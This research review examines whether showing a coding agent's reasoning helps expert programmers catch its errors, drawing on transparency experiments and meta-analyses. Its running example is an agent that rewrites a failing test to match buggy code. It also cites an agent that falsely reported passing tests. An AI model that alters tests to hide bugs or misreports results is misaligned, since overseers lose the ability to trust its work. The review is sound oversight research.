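# Does showing an agent's reasoning to expert operators improve their oversight?

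## What counts as showing reasoning, and what counts as better oversight?

Agent transparency means showing the person who supervises an automated system what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested for years whether this helps, often in simulated military tasks such as directing drones. The same question now arises for coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which use a language model to read, write and run software with some independence. These agents produce a lot of text about their work. Researchers don't yet know whether a skilled programmer who reads that text steps in at the right moments more often than one who doesn't.

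Suppose a test in an invoicing library starts to fail because it expects a total of 107.50 and the function returns 107.49. A programmer hands the failure to an agent and watches. The agent opens the test and the function, runs the test suite, writes that the expected value predates a change in the rounding rule, and starts to edit the test rather than the function. The programmer can let it continue, redirect it or stop it. If the rounding rule did change, the edit is right and interrupting wastes a few minutes. If it didn't, the agent is about to erase the only evidence of a bug. Every test will pass afterwards in either case. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), the most common worry, named by 13, was this kind of subtle bug that passes review.

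A test edit alone doesn't settle the matter, because agents often edit tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits (saved sets of changes) added or modified test files, against 13% of other commits. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of 1,259 performance fixes by agents, 37% touched a test file. Of those 472 fixes, 25% changed existing test cases, another 19% both changed and added cases, and three removed tests. Crude tampering looks rare, at least in the one sample where a researcher screened for it. In the 504 steps by four coding agents covered in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), no agent marked a test to be skipped or produced code that passed the agent's version of the tests but failed the original tests. Stopping the agent at every test edit would therefore probably block a lot of good work, but a programmer who never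 checked these edits would eventually approve one that hides a bug.

### Why watching is hard

In this report, oversight means that a person, the operator, notices when the agent is wrong or off course and intervenes correctly, while letting good work through. An expert operator has professional skill in the task itself, as a licensed reactor operator or an experienced programmer does. Someone can have this skill without having practiced with the particular agent, and vice versa.

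Bainbridge (1983), writing about process plants in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why monitoring automation is a poor job to give anyone. A company installs automatic control because it does better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. To check it, the operator has to know what correct behaviour would look like, which takes special training or special displays. Bainbridge also cited experiments in which even motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a source where very little happens, and she argued that operators will not effectively monitor a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

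The half-hour figure applies poorly to coding agents, because their screens are busy, but the point about logs applies rather well, since a programmer can scroll through a page of reasoning in the same state of mind. Competing work makes the problem worse. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, ties complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A programmer who reviews a colleague's code while the agent runs is in that situation. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe the general problem as an "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable the system is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

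A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments ranked the conditions within each experiment by how much the automation did, ranked the outcomes, and correlated the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (an average of 0.51), but with worse performance when the system broke down and people had to take over by hand (−0.34, from nine experiments). Both correlations were much stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected the action. A coding agent is well past the analysis stage, since it selects the edit and makes it. More automation also tended to reduce workload, the mental effort that people reported, and situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

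These figures are rough. Rank correlations don't give the size of the loss, and all but four of the experiments used students. The trade-off looked no different in the three experiments that used experts, though three is very few. The failures were also total breakdowns, after which people had to do the task themselves. A plausible wrong edit is a different kind of failure and may well be harder to spot. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants, where automatic control can compensate for a developing fault until the fault is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, whereas an agent that adjusts a test to fit a bug hides the bug.

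### Seeing into an agent

Bainbridge also proposed an early version of transparency. She argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even when this is technically inefficient. An operator who disagrees with the result can then trace the decisions back to the point where the disagreement begins.

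The word "transparency" has two nearly opposite uses, which van de Merwe and colleagues call "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". A remote-controlled robot is transparent in the seeing-through sense when its operator forgets that they are working through a machine. Oversight depends on seeing-into, which means the operator can see what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next.

Even within that sense, researchers disagree about whether transparency belongs to the operator or the interface. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes it as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, describe it as the interface's ability to give the operator an understanding of the agent's intent, performance, plans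 and reasoning. The difference matters when interpreting experiments, because the first definition makes the claim that transparency improves awareness nearly circular. The second also partly assumes that the display succeeds. It is safer to use "transparency" only for the display of the information, which leaves open whether anyone reads it, understands it or acts on it.

Chen and colleagues' Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which has shaped much of the later research, sorts this information into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. For the invoicing job, that might be: "Goal: make the invoice test pass. Now editing the expected total." Level 2 is the rationale, including the constraints the agent considered: "The expected total predates the new rounding rule, and the instructions forbid changes to the public function."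 Level 3 is the projected outcome, with its likelihood and uncertainty: "All tests should pass after this edit. The export module may still use the old rule."

The SAT model borrows its three-part structure from situation awareness, where understanding builds on perception and anticipation builds on understanding, but its own levels need not build on each other. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) treats them as independent kinds of information, and Chen and colleagues thought that an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. Experimenters, however, have usually added the levels cumulatively, so the condition with the most information contains everything in the others. The meaning of "high transparency" also varies. Among the studies Bhaskara reviewed, in one it meant that the display included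 the agent's uncertainty, and in another that it gave the time of the report on which the agent had based its advice. Strictly speaking, "showing the reasoning" means showing level 2, so comparing a bare display with a full one can't isolate its effect.

### What a coding agent can put on the screen

A coding agent's interface offers the programmer several kinds of material, most of which mix SAT levels. The reasoning trace is the text that the language model writes before or between its actions and before its final answer. (Many papers use "trace" for the whole record of a run, including tool calls.) A trace summary is a shorter account, usually written by a model, that the interface shows instead of the full text. The action log records what the agent did. The table gives invented examples from the invoicing job.

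| Display | In the invoicing job | What the programmer can check with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full reasoning trace | Several paragraphs that weigh a bug in the function against an outdated test | Whether the text considers the other explanation at all |
| Trace summary | "Updated an outdated expectation after a rounding change" | The conclusion, with little of the route to it |
| Plan | Reproduce the failure, correct the expected value, run the suite | The direction of the work, before any edit |
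| Action log | Files read, commands run, edits made, results returned | Whether the agent ever opened the file that defines the rounding rule |
| Code changes | One line, 107.50 replaced by 107.49 | What will enter the codebase |
| Test results | All tests pass | Whether the code satisfies the tests, including the altered one |

In this case, the action log may be the most useful of these, because it shows whether the agent looked at the rounding rule or its history. If the agent looked at neither, the sentence about a change of rule is a guess, even if it sounds sensible.

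Traces, trace summaries and many plans are text that a model composed, whereas logs, code changes and test results are records of what happened. Whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it states the considerations that drove the agent's behaviour, is a further question. Experienced users seem to notice the difference between composed text and records. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) interviewed 12 of them, who valued information about how the agent divides up a task, which tools it uses and what the intermediate states are, but questioned the reliability of summaries that the agent writes. Plans consist largely of level 1 material. Of 85 plan files in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), 54 had sections on implementation steps, 46 on files and locations, 40 on testing, and 18 on analysis and findings. One repository supplied 66 of the 85 files, so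 those counts may reflect one team's habits.

Records can also mislead. According to *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), developers who find generated code hard to review often fall back on test results. Those results are only as reliable as the tests. In one task in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the agent OpenCode ended with a message that its one test had passed, but its code failed all three hidden tests that the researcher used to judge the work.

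### Measuring oversight

An experiment on oversight has to include both good and bad advice. Otherwise, researchers can't tell operators who check the advice from those who simply accept it. In a common design, the agent recommends Plan A over Plan B and is sometimes wrong, and the participant chooses between the plans. This gives four possible results, because the recommendation can be right or wrong and the participant can follow or reject it.

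| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent is right | Hit | Miss |
| Agent is wrong | False alarm | Correct rejection |

These names come from signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions made on uncertain evidence, and they are counterintuitive for programmers. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives factory inspection as one application, where the signal is an unacceptable item and a hit is a fault found. Research on transparency instead treats correct advice as the signal, so a hit is accepting good advice, a correct rejection is catching an error, and a false alarm is accepting bad advice.

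Let H be the hit rate, the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and F the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is 1 − F. The two standard measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, captures how well the operator tells correct advice from wrong advice. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. Response bias, c, captures the general tendency to agree or disagree, whatever the quality of the advice, and negative values mean a lean towards agreeing.

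Suppose two programmers each review 100 correct edits and 100 wrong ones. Programmer A accepts 93 of the correct edits and 31 of the wrong ones, while programmer B accepts 84 and 16. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they are equally good at telling correct edits from wrong ones. But A accepts edits more readily, with a c of about −0.5 compared with 0 for B, and so has a higher hit rate but lets through nearly twice as many errors. If each then reviews 1,000 edits from an agent that is right 95% of the time, A will pass about 16 bad edits and send back about 67 good ones, while B will pass 8 and send back about 152. Which of them is the better overseer depends on how much worse it is to pass a bad edit than to send back a good one.

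d′ can rise without operators catching more errors. If they agree with the agent more often when it is right (H rises) and just as often as before when it is wrong (F stays the same), d′ rises and c moves towards agreement. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports this pattern with a more transparent display. For the programmer with the rounding bug, the first number to check is the correct rejection rate, which is how often operators reject the agent's output when it is wrong.

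As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, d′ is independent of bias only if the operator's impressions of good and bad advice both follow normal curves with equal spread, and an experiment with simple accept-or-reject answers can't test that assumption. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z, so researchers adjust it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials of that kind. When an experiment includes few wrong recommendations, this adjustment can noticeably change the result.

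A larger gap lies between rejecting an error and fixing it. When there are only two plans, anyone who rejects the wrong one has picked the right one. Chen and colleagues list another outcome, in which the agent is wrong and the operator overrides it with an adjustment that is also wrong. That must be common in programming, where someone who refuses the test edit still has to find the bug. Correct rejections in these experiments are therefore a much better measure of how well operators notice errors than of how well they intervene.

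### Trust, satisfaction and the feeling of understanding

Many studies also ask operators how much they trust the agent or how usable they find the display, but neither rating measures oversight. Chen and colleagues did not expect trust to increase with transparency, because a display that reveals an agent to be unreliable should lower it. A rise in trust is an improvement if operators had trusted the agent less than it deserved. Otherwise it moves them towards overtrust, where they rely on the system more than its accuracy warrants and so let wrong output through. The ratings also change inconsistently across studies. In Bhaskara's review, trust rose in one study only when the display included the agent's uncertainty, while in another, showing the agent's reasoning raised trust but adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Information about uncertainty was associated with higher usability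 scores in one study and lower scores in another.

The feeling of having understood is harder to dismiss because it comes from real checking. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described following an agent as it alternated between reasoning and work, seeing that the work related directly to the reasoning, and reading the closing summary. He said he could then see that "it did the right thing based on what it said". He had checked that the agent's account matched its actions. In the invoicing job, the agent wrote that the test was out of date and then changed the test, so its account and actions would match even if nobody had ever changed the rounding rule.

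Confidence can also rise more than accuracy when an interface is designed to expose mistakes, so a study that measures only confidence can overstate the interface's benefit. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which participants found basic records of an agent's actions cumbersome for verification. The researchers then designed an interface to help people find errors, and it improved participants' confidence more than their accuracy.

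## Does transparency improve operators' performance on average?

At least five reviews of the transparency experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023, and they reached different conclusions. Three assessed the results study by study. Two of those were cautiously favourable, and the third found the evidence incomplete or inconclusive. The other two reviews pooled effect sizes. One found a large drop in errors, while the other couldn't establish an average benefit. More recent meta-analyses of AI advice suggest that the results depend a lot on what an experiment compares the transparent display with.

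### Tallying the studies

Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft had only five experiments to review in 2020. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' summary, they found emerging evidence that operators used automation more accurately when they saw more of its workings, possible evidence of better situation awareness, and a possible increase in workload, based on pupil size in one study. But more transparency did not consistently improve performance. Bhaskara had concluded much the same in her 2017 report. Information about the agent's reasoning generally helped, but in some experiments adding further information made operators perform worse. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson also reviewed five experiments in 2020, two of which were in the review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft, and judged the evidence for the main transparency models incomplete or inconclusive.

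Van de Merwe and colleagues' own 2022 review was broader. They searched for experiments on safety-critical work published from 2000 to the start of 2021 and kept 17, about half of them on military tasks. The table gives the results. A study counts as "better" if any of its comparisons showed an improvement.

| Outcome | Better | No difference | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Situation awareness (nine studies) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
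| Workload | 4 (lower) | All others that reported it | 2 (higher) |
| Accuracy of decisions | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Responses were also faster in four studies and slower in one. One of the two increases in workload consisted of longer looks at the display. The other seems to have come from extra reading, which participants rated as physical effort.

The gains in situation awareness are weaker evidence of better oversight than the decision results are, because an operator can know what the agent is doing and still approve the wrong edit. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance.

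The results also depended on the operator's job. In six studies, participants responded to an agent's proposals, for instance by choosing a plan for defending a base with unmanned vehicles. Three of these found that people made better use of good proposals and rejected more bad ones, one found no difference, and none found a change in workload. In another of the six, airline pilots checked the recommended diversions less when they saw more information, which could mean they needed fewer checks or trusted the agent too much.

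In five studies, participants supervised the automation and took over when necessary. Three found benefits such as faster responses, but one of them, a set of nuclear simulator experiments, also found that operators detected fewer problems when an agent ran the whole plant. A fourth found more workload and no gain. In the other six studies, participants only watched, and the only team that measured their performance found no difference. A programmer who approves each of a coding agent's edits is closest to the participants in the first five studies, and one who lets the agent run and interrupts when needed is closest to those who only watched.

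Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that transparency looked promising for both of those jobs, without increasing workload. That seems a fair reading of the tally, but the tally is weak evidence. It counts an experiment with 10 participants the same as one with 176, and the sample included both. It also treats a result that misses statistical significance as evidence of no effect. If transparency improved performance by 0.4 standard deviations, and 17 teams each compared two groups of 25 people, fewer than 30% of such experiments would reach significance. A reviewer would probably count about five improvements and 12 cases of "no difference", even though the effect was real in all 17.

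### Pooling the effects

A meta-analysis avoids this problem by combining the studies' effect sizes rather than their conclusions. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) covered 81 studies, according to *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi's slides on her doctoral research. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a master's thesis that Wickens co-advised, gives the meta-analysis's main results as effect sizes, presumably in standard deviations.

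| Effect of more transparency on | Overall | Routine tasks | Recovery after automation fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

By the usual rule of thumb, an effect of 0.8 is large. A drop of 0.99 would mean that the average operator with the transparent display made fewer errors than about 84% of operators without it. This is the most favourable result in any of the reviews.

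The last column matters most for oversight, and its results are less encouraging. When the automation failed, which is when operators are most needed, errors fell by less than half as much as in routine work, while dependence rose about four times as much. Greater dependence on a failing system isn't necessarily bad, since an operator may sensibly keep using the parts that still work, and errors did fall overall.

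Rajabiyazdi applied stricter conditions in her 2023 dissertation at the University of Toronto. She accepted only randomised experiments in which people faced some uncertainty and risk and the researchers varied how much information the automation disclosed. She found 46, of which 30 measured task performance. She then separated experiments that added one type of information from those that added two or more, which avoids the problem with cumulative displays. In the simplest case, one group sees information A and the other sees A and B, so any difference should come from B.

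Her calculation has three steps. The first puts every experiment on the same scale by computing a standardised effect, Cohen's d:

d = (mean with transparency − mean without) / standard deviation

Many papers don't report those means in a usable form, so she worked out d from the reported F statistic, the sample size and the design. The second step averages the effects with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. Each effect dᵢ receives a weight

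wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

where vᵢ is the uncertainty due to the limited sample and τ² is the variance of the true effects across studies. If the true effects vary a lot, τ² dominates and a very large experiment counts for only slightly more than a small one.

The third step asks a more practical question: what would happen if someone added transparency to a new system? The answer is a prediction interval, usually calculated as

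μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where μ is the average effect, SE is its standard error and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies. The more familiar confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average. The prediction interval also includes the variation between systems, so it is wider.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the effect in a new system could differ from the average. Suppose ten experiments have an average effect of 0.30, each has a sampling variance of 0.09, and the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −0.01 to 0.61, so transparency probably helps on average, but the interval narrowly includes zero. The 95% prediction interval for the effect in a new system runs from about −0.7 to 1.3, so transparency could improve its operators' performance a great deal or make it much worse.

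In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi compared ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies. This doesn't show that transparency has no effect, because ten experiments with different tasks leave the average uncertain. When she grouped the studies by the level of skill involved, only one fell in the high-skill group.

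Her analysis was also unfinished. She had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias, which arises when experiments that find a benefit are more likely to be published. Correcting for this bias would probably lower the estimate. She left out some experiments because their reporting was incomplete, and she had not yet pooled the results for trust, workload or situation awareness. She concluded that there was little evidence for transparency as a generalisable principle. This is a reasonable judgement of the evidence in 2023, but it doesn't rule out benefits in particular settings. Pooled results from a single drone task, where the comparison is much cleaner, are more favourable.

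Rajabiyazdi had also run her own experiment, in which 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of parts in a hydraulic system, such as a pump or a valve, with help from a machine learning model. For each part, they chose whether to leave it, expect to replace it, or replace it immediately. The students saw the model's rationale as a graph of how much each measurement counted, as a set of decision rules, or as both. She found no evidence that the rationale improved their reliance decisions, trust, performance or workload.

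This experiment is closer to the coding question than most of the drone studies, because it varied the reason given for a conclusion and its participants had some relevant training. But they were students rather than maintenance engineers, and a sample of 24 provides only weak evidence. Even when every participant sees every display, an experiment of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.6 standard deviations or larger.

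### Why the reviews disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from method. Van de Merwe and colleagues could report a promising trend from 17 studies because they tallied results, which doesn't require the studies to measure the same thing. Differences in statistical reporting prevented the more rigorous quantitative comparison they had considered. Rajabiyazdi required comparable experiments and had ten in that analysis, too few to estimate the average effect precisely when results vary so much.

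The reviews also cover different kinds of information under the same name. Among van de Merwe and colleagues' 17 studies, transparency could mean a drone's projected flight path, an automated wingman's statement that it intended to support the pilot, or a spoken report of which piece of plant equipment had failed and why. Sargent and colleagues' definition, according to Short, also includes the automation's confidence in its own prediction and the raw data behind it. One of Rajabiyazdi's slides is headed "Transparency is a mess". An average across all of these is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them.

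All of van de Merwe and colleagues' studies used cumulative displays, so it is hard to tell how much the agent's reasons contributed. An operator who chose better with the full display may have used a fuel estimate and ignored the rationale. In the invoicing example, a programmer who sees both the agent's explanation and the history of the rounding rule might catch the bad edit from the history alone.

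The reliability of the automation may matter too. Short gave participants snowfall forecasts that were either 70% or 90% reliable, with or without the raw data, and asked whether to close a school. Two experiments, with 208 and 163 people, showed trends towards a greater benefit from the raw data when the forecasts were less reliable. If that holds generally, the average effect in a review will depend on how often the systems in its sample were wrong.

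The reviews provide little evidence about experts. Twelve of the 17 studies reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues used people without relevant expertise, typically students or members of the public. They count four others as studies of subject matter experts, but two of those used car drivers, one used licensed nuclear operators and one used airline pilots. Skilled operators might gain less from an explanation because they already know most of what it contains, or more because they can tell when it is wrong, and the averages don't show which is more likely.

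### Explanations added to AI advice

A separate body of research tests whether people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. The tasks are simpler than supervising an agent, since the person usually receives one prediction and makes one choice. But there are more of these experiments, and some compare the same kind of advice with and without an explanation, a comparison that the transparency reviews rarely isolate.

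The most informative synthesis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), analysed 33 studies from 27 articles. In these studies, people classified cases, and each participant worked with only one kind of support. Performance was the share of correct decisions. People who received AI advice with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received AI advice alone (0.01 to 0.16).

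The gap between those two numbers explains much of why explanations can look useful in one study and nearly useless in another. Most of the 0.52 probably comes from the advice. An effect of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person who saw only the advice between 52% and 53% of the time.

Even that estimate may be slightly high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The benefit of explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07, and its interval just included zero. Haag found no sign of publication bias, which Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

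Those explanations showed which inputs had influenced a prediction, what change would have reversed it, or which past cases were similar. None gave a running account of work in progress. A programmer can also check an agent's statement about a file far more directly than a participant can check a list of influential inputs. Haag's result is therefore good evidence against assuming that simply providing an explanation helps, but only indirect evidence about coding agents.

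*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a larger and broader meta-analysis of how people and AI perform together. It pooled more than 300 effects and found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Operators can easily worsen results by overruling a more accurate system.

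The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically. The October 2026 run of *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI. In it, people working with AI beat people working alone by 0.53 but again fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is only weak evidence for showing reasoning because, like Haag's first comparison, it doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. It also compares different experiments, and the ones with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as using a stronger AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

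One objection to all these averages is that they don't account for practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 meta-analysis, argues that experiments should incorporate human learning and test its effects. A programmer who has used the same agent for months may well benefit more from its explanations than someone seeing them for the first time.

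Better average performance need not mean better oversight. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations tend to make people trust an AI whether or not it is correct. If the AI is usually better than the person, this trust raises the team's average score without making the person any better at spotting the AI's mistakes. If the AI makes more mistakes than the person, the same trust lowers the score. On this account, an explanation improves decisions when it helps the person verify the answer. For example, a programmer can check an agent's claim that the rounding rule changed if the agent links to the commit that changed it, but without the link the claim only gives them a reason to agree.

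## Does it help operators catch errors, or only agree more often?

The clearest evidence on whether transparency helps operators catch errors comes from a series of experiments at the University of Western Australia, in which students assigned drones to missions with help from a recommender that was sometimes wrong. On average, a more transparent display helped the students accept good advice but did not help them reject bad advice.

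### The drone-assignment task

In each mission, the participant sends one of two uncrewed vehicles to a search area. The vehicles may fly, drive or float. Each has three scores: how long it would take to arrive, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it would use. Lower is better for all three, and percentages show how much each score matters in that mission. A map also shows conditions such as rain or traffic. Conditions on a vehicle's path change its scores, and the participant can ignore the rest.

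Suppose arrival time and discoverability each carry 45% of the weight, and fuel carries 10%. Vehicle 1 is faster and harder to discover, while vehicle 2 uses less fuel, so vehicle 1 looks better. But a storm on vehicle 1's path adds eight minutes to its journey, which makes it slower than vehicle 2. Vehicle 2 is now better on time and fuel, which together carry 55% of the weight, so it is the right choice.

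An automated aid, the Recommender, uses the same information to choose a vehicle, then presents its choice as Plan A and the other vehicle as Plan B. When it is wrong, it has left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. In the example, a Recommender that left out the storm would recommend vehicle 1. The participant picks a plan, usually within about half a minute, and then learns which plan was right.

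The low-transparency display includes a table with larger rows for the more important scores. The high-transparency display also marks which vehicle the Recommender rates better on each score, and its bar graphs show the conditions the Recommender took into account, the amounts it added or subtracted, and the final scores. If the Recommender had left out the storm, no storm symbol would appear above the bar for vehicle 1's arrival time. Participants could therefore find evidence of every error by comparing the high-transparency display with the map.

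The researchers also included missions in which the Recommender miscalculated but still chose the right vehicle, so participants could not succeed just by rejecting the advice whenever they spotted a flaw. Coding agents can also give a partly wrong reason for a correct edit.

### More good advice accepted, hardly any more errors caught

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 undergraduates each completed 100 missions with each display. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw its confidence level. This made no overall difference, so the figures below come from the 64 students who did not see it.

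With the richer display, their hit rate rose from 0.85 to 0.91, while their correct rejection rate barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.73. A summary table in the paper swaps the two hit rates, apparently by mistake, since the statistical tests and the more detailed results both show an increase. The table below converts these rates into decisions. Its last three rows apply the same rates to an agent that is right 95% of the time.

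| | Low transparency | High transparency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| **Per 100 decisions, advice right 75% of the time** | | |
| Correct decisions | 81.75 | 86.5 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 11.25 | 6.75 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 7 | 6.75 |
| **Per 100 decisions, advice right 95% of the time** | | |
| Correct decisions | 84.35 | 90.1 |
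| Good recommendations rejected | 14.25 | 8.55 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 1.4 | 1.35 |

The students made nearly five more correct decisions in every 100, but almost all of the gain came from rejecting good advice less often. They could have caught more errors, since they still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations. In practice missions before the experiment, the same students chose correctly 84% of the time without any advice, slightly more often than they later did with advice and the plainer display. They would presumably have improved with practice anyway, so the advice may have helped them very little until they could see the reasoning behind it.

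The figures for the more reliable agent are only an illustration, because people would probably accept more advice from a better agent. But they show that the correct rejection rate contributes little to overall accuracy when errors are rare. With the richer display, an operator would stop one extra error in about 2,000 decisions and wrongly reject nearly six fewer good recommendations in every 100. An operator who accepted everything would be right 95 times out of 100, more often than an operator using either display, but would let through all five errors instead of one or two.

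With the plainer display, the operator rejects 14.25 good recommendations to stop 3.6 bad ones. Even ignoring the operator's time, reviewing the advice is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about four times as much harm as an unnecessary rejection. With the richer display, that threshold falls to about 2.3 times. Transparency can therefore reduce unnecessary rejections without helping operators catch more errors.

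The students got better at telling good advice from bad with the richer display, as average sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.79 to 2.18. But they also leaned further towards agreement, with response bias (c) moving from −0.23 to −0.40. By a rough calculation from the group's average rates, if they had discriminated this well but leaned towards agreement only as much as with the plainer display, they would have accepted about 89% of the good advice and rejected about 77% of the bad.

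Leaning towards agreement produces the most correct decisions when advice is right three times out of four and all correct decisions count equally, so the students' lean doesn't mean they were careless. By the same rough calculation, the best value of c for that purpose would have been about −0.56, so they leaned towards agreement less than they should have.

A single experiment could easily miss a small gain in error detection, but the group later pooled six experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. Two of the six were new, with 73 and 88 students, and used a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. Across all six, the richer display raised hit rates and sensitivity but not correct rejection rates, and it made participants more inclined to agree with the automation. Participants also decided faster, reported less workload, trusted the automation more and found it more usable,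 although not every experiment contributed to those results.

In the two new experiments, the richer display raised hit rates among students who saw it in the last block of missions, but not among those who were just starting. Correct rejection rates did not follow this pattern, so a couple of hours' practice seems to have helped people use the display to confirm good advice but not to catch bad advice. Months of practice could have a different effect.

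The pooled result is fairly solid for students doing this task, but it comes from one research group. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an earlier experiment with several uncrewed vehicles in which more transparency lowered the correct rejection rate and made participants worse at telling good advice from bad.

Agreeing more often can be an improvement when operators have been rejecting good advice. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked 72 students to steer a simulated ship away from collisions with help from an aid that was right about 87% of the time. In an earlier version of the task, students had followed the aid only 71% of the time, and they had passed much closer to the other ship when they ignored it. The researchers then added the rules of navigation to the aid's calculation and told the students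 about the change. Students followed the aid more often and steered more safely. This comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the new calculation, but students had clearly been agreeing too little. Showing an agent's reasoning may well also help a programmer who keeps rejecting good edits from a capable agent.

### Reliable agents get less scrutiny

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) used the drone task to test whether transparency helps more with a less reliable agent or a more reliable one. In the experiment, 193 people worked with a Recommender that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Half saw only the Recommender's final scores for each vehicle, and the other half also saw how it had calculated them. This is closer to a test of showing the reasoning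 than the 2024 experiment was, because both groups saw the scores and only one saw the calculations.

Under a stricter definition of a hit, participants had to choose the right plan and also say correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate, so blind agreement would not always count. They scored fewer hits with the less detailed display when the Recommender was unreliable, but when they saw the full calculation, their hit rates were about the same at both levels of reliability. Seeing the calculation apparently let them judge each recommendation on its merits instead of rejecting good advice because the Recommender had often been wrong.

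The full working gave no such protection against bad advice. At 90% reliability, participants rejected 65% of the wrong recommendations with the full working and 67% without it. Participants who saw the full working had a correct rejection rate 11 points lower with the reliable Recommender than with the unreliable one. That drop is less certain, because it reached significance in what appears to be a one-sided test and the overall analysis found no interaction between reliability and transparency. Participants in the 90% group also saw at most 12 wrong recommendations each, so their individual rates are noisy.

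People made their fastest correct decisions when the Recommender was reliable and the display was at its most detailed. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants examined the information less closely because the Recommender was usually right. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether people didn't look at the information or looked and didn't understand it. Either way, the result is a warning for programmers, because an agent that people use every day is likely to be more like the reliable Recommender than the unreliable one.

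In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) measured how often participants in a similar task checked the advice with a calculator, which cost them money each time. Those with the more transparent display checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count less checking as a benefit, along with faster decisions. That is reasonable if the display made the calculator unnecessary, but less checking could also be a sign of overtrust, as it could with the airline pilots who checked recommended diversions less. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be a programmer who reads the explanation and doesn't run the code.

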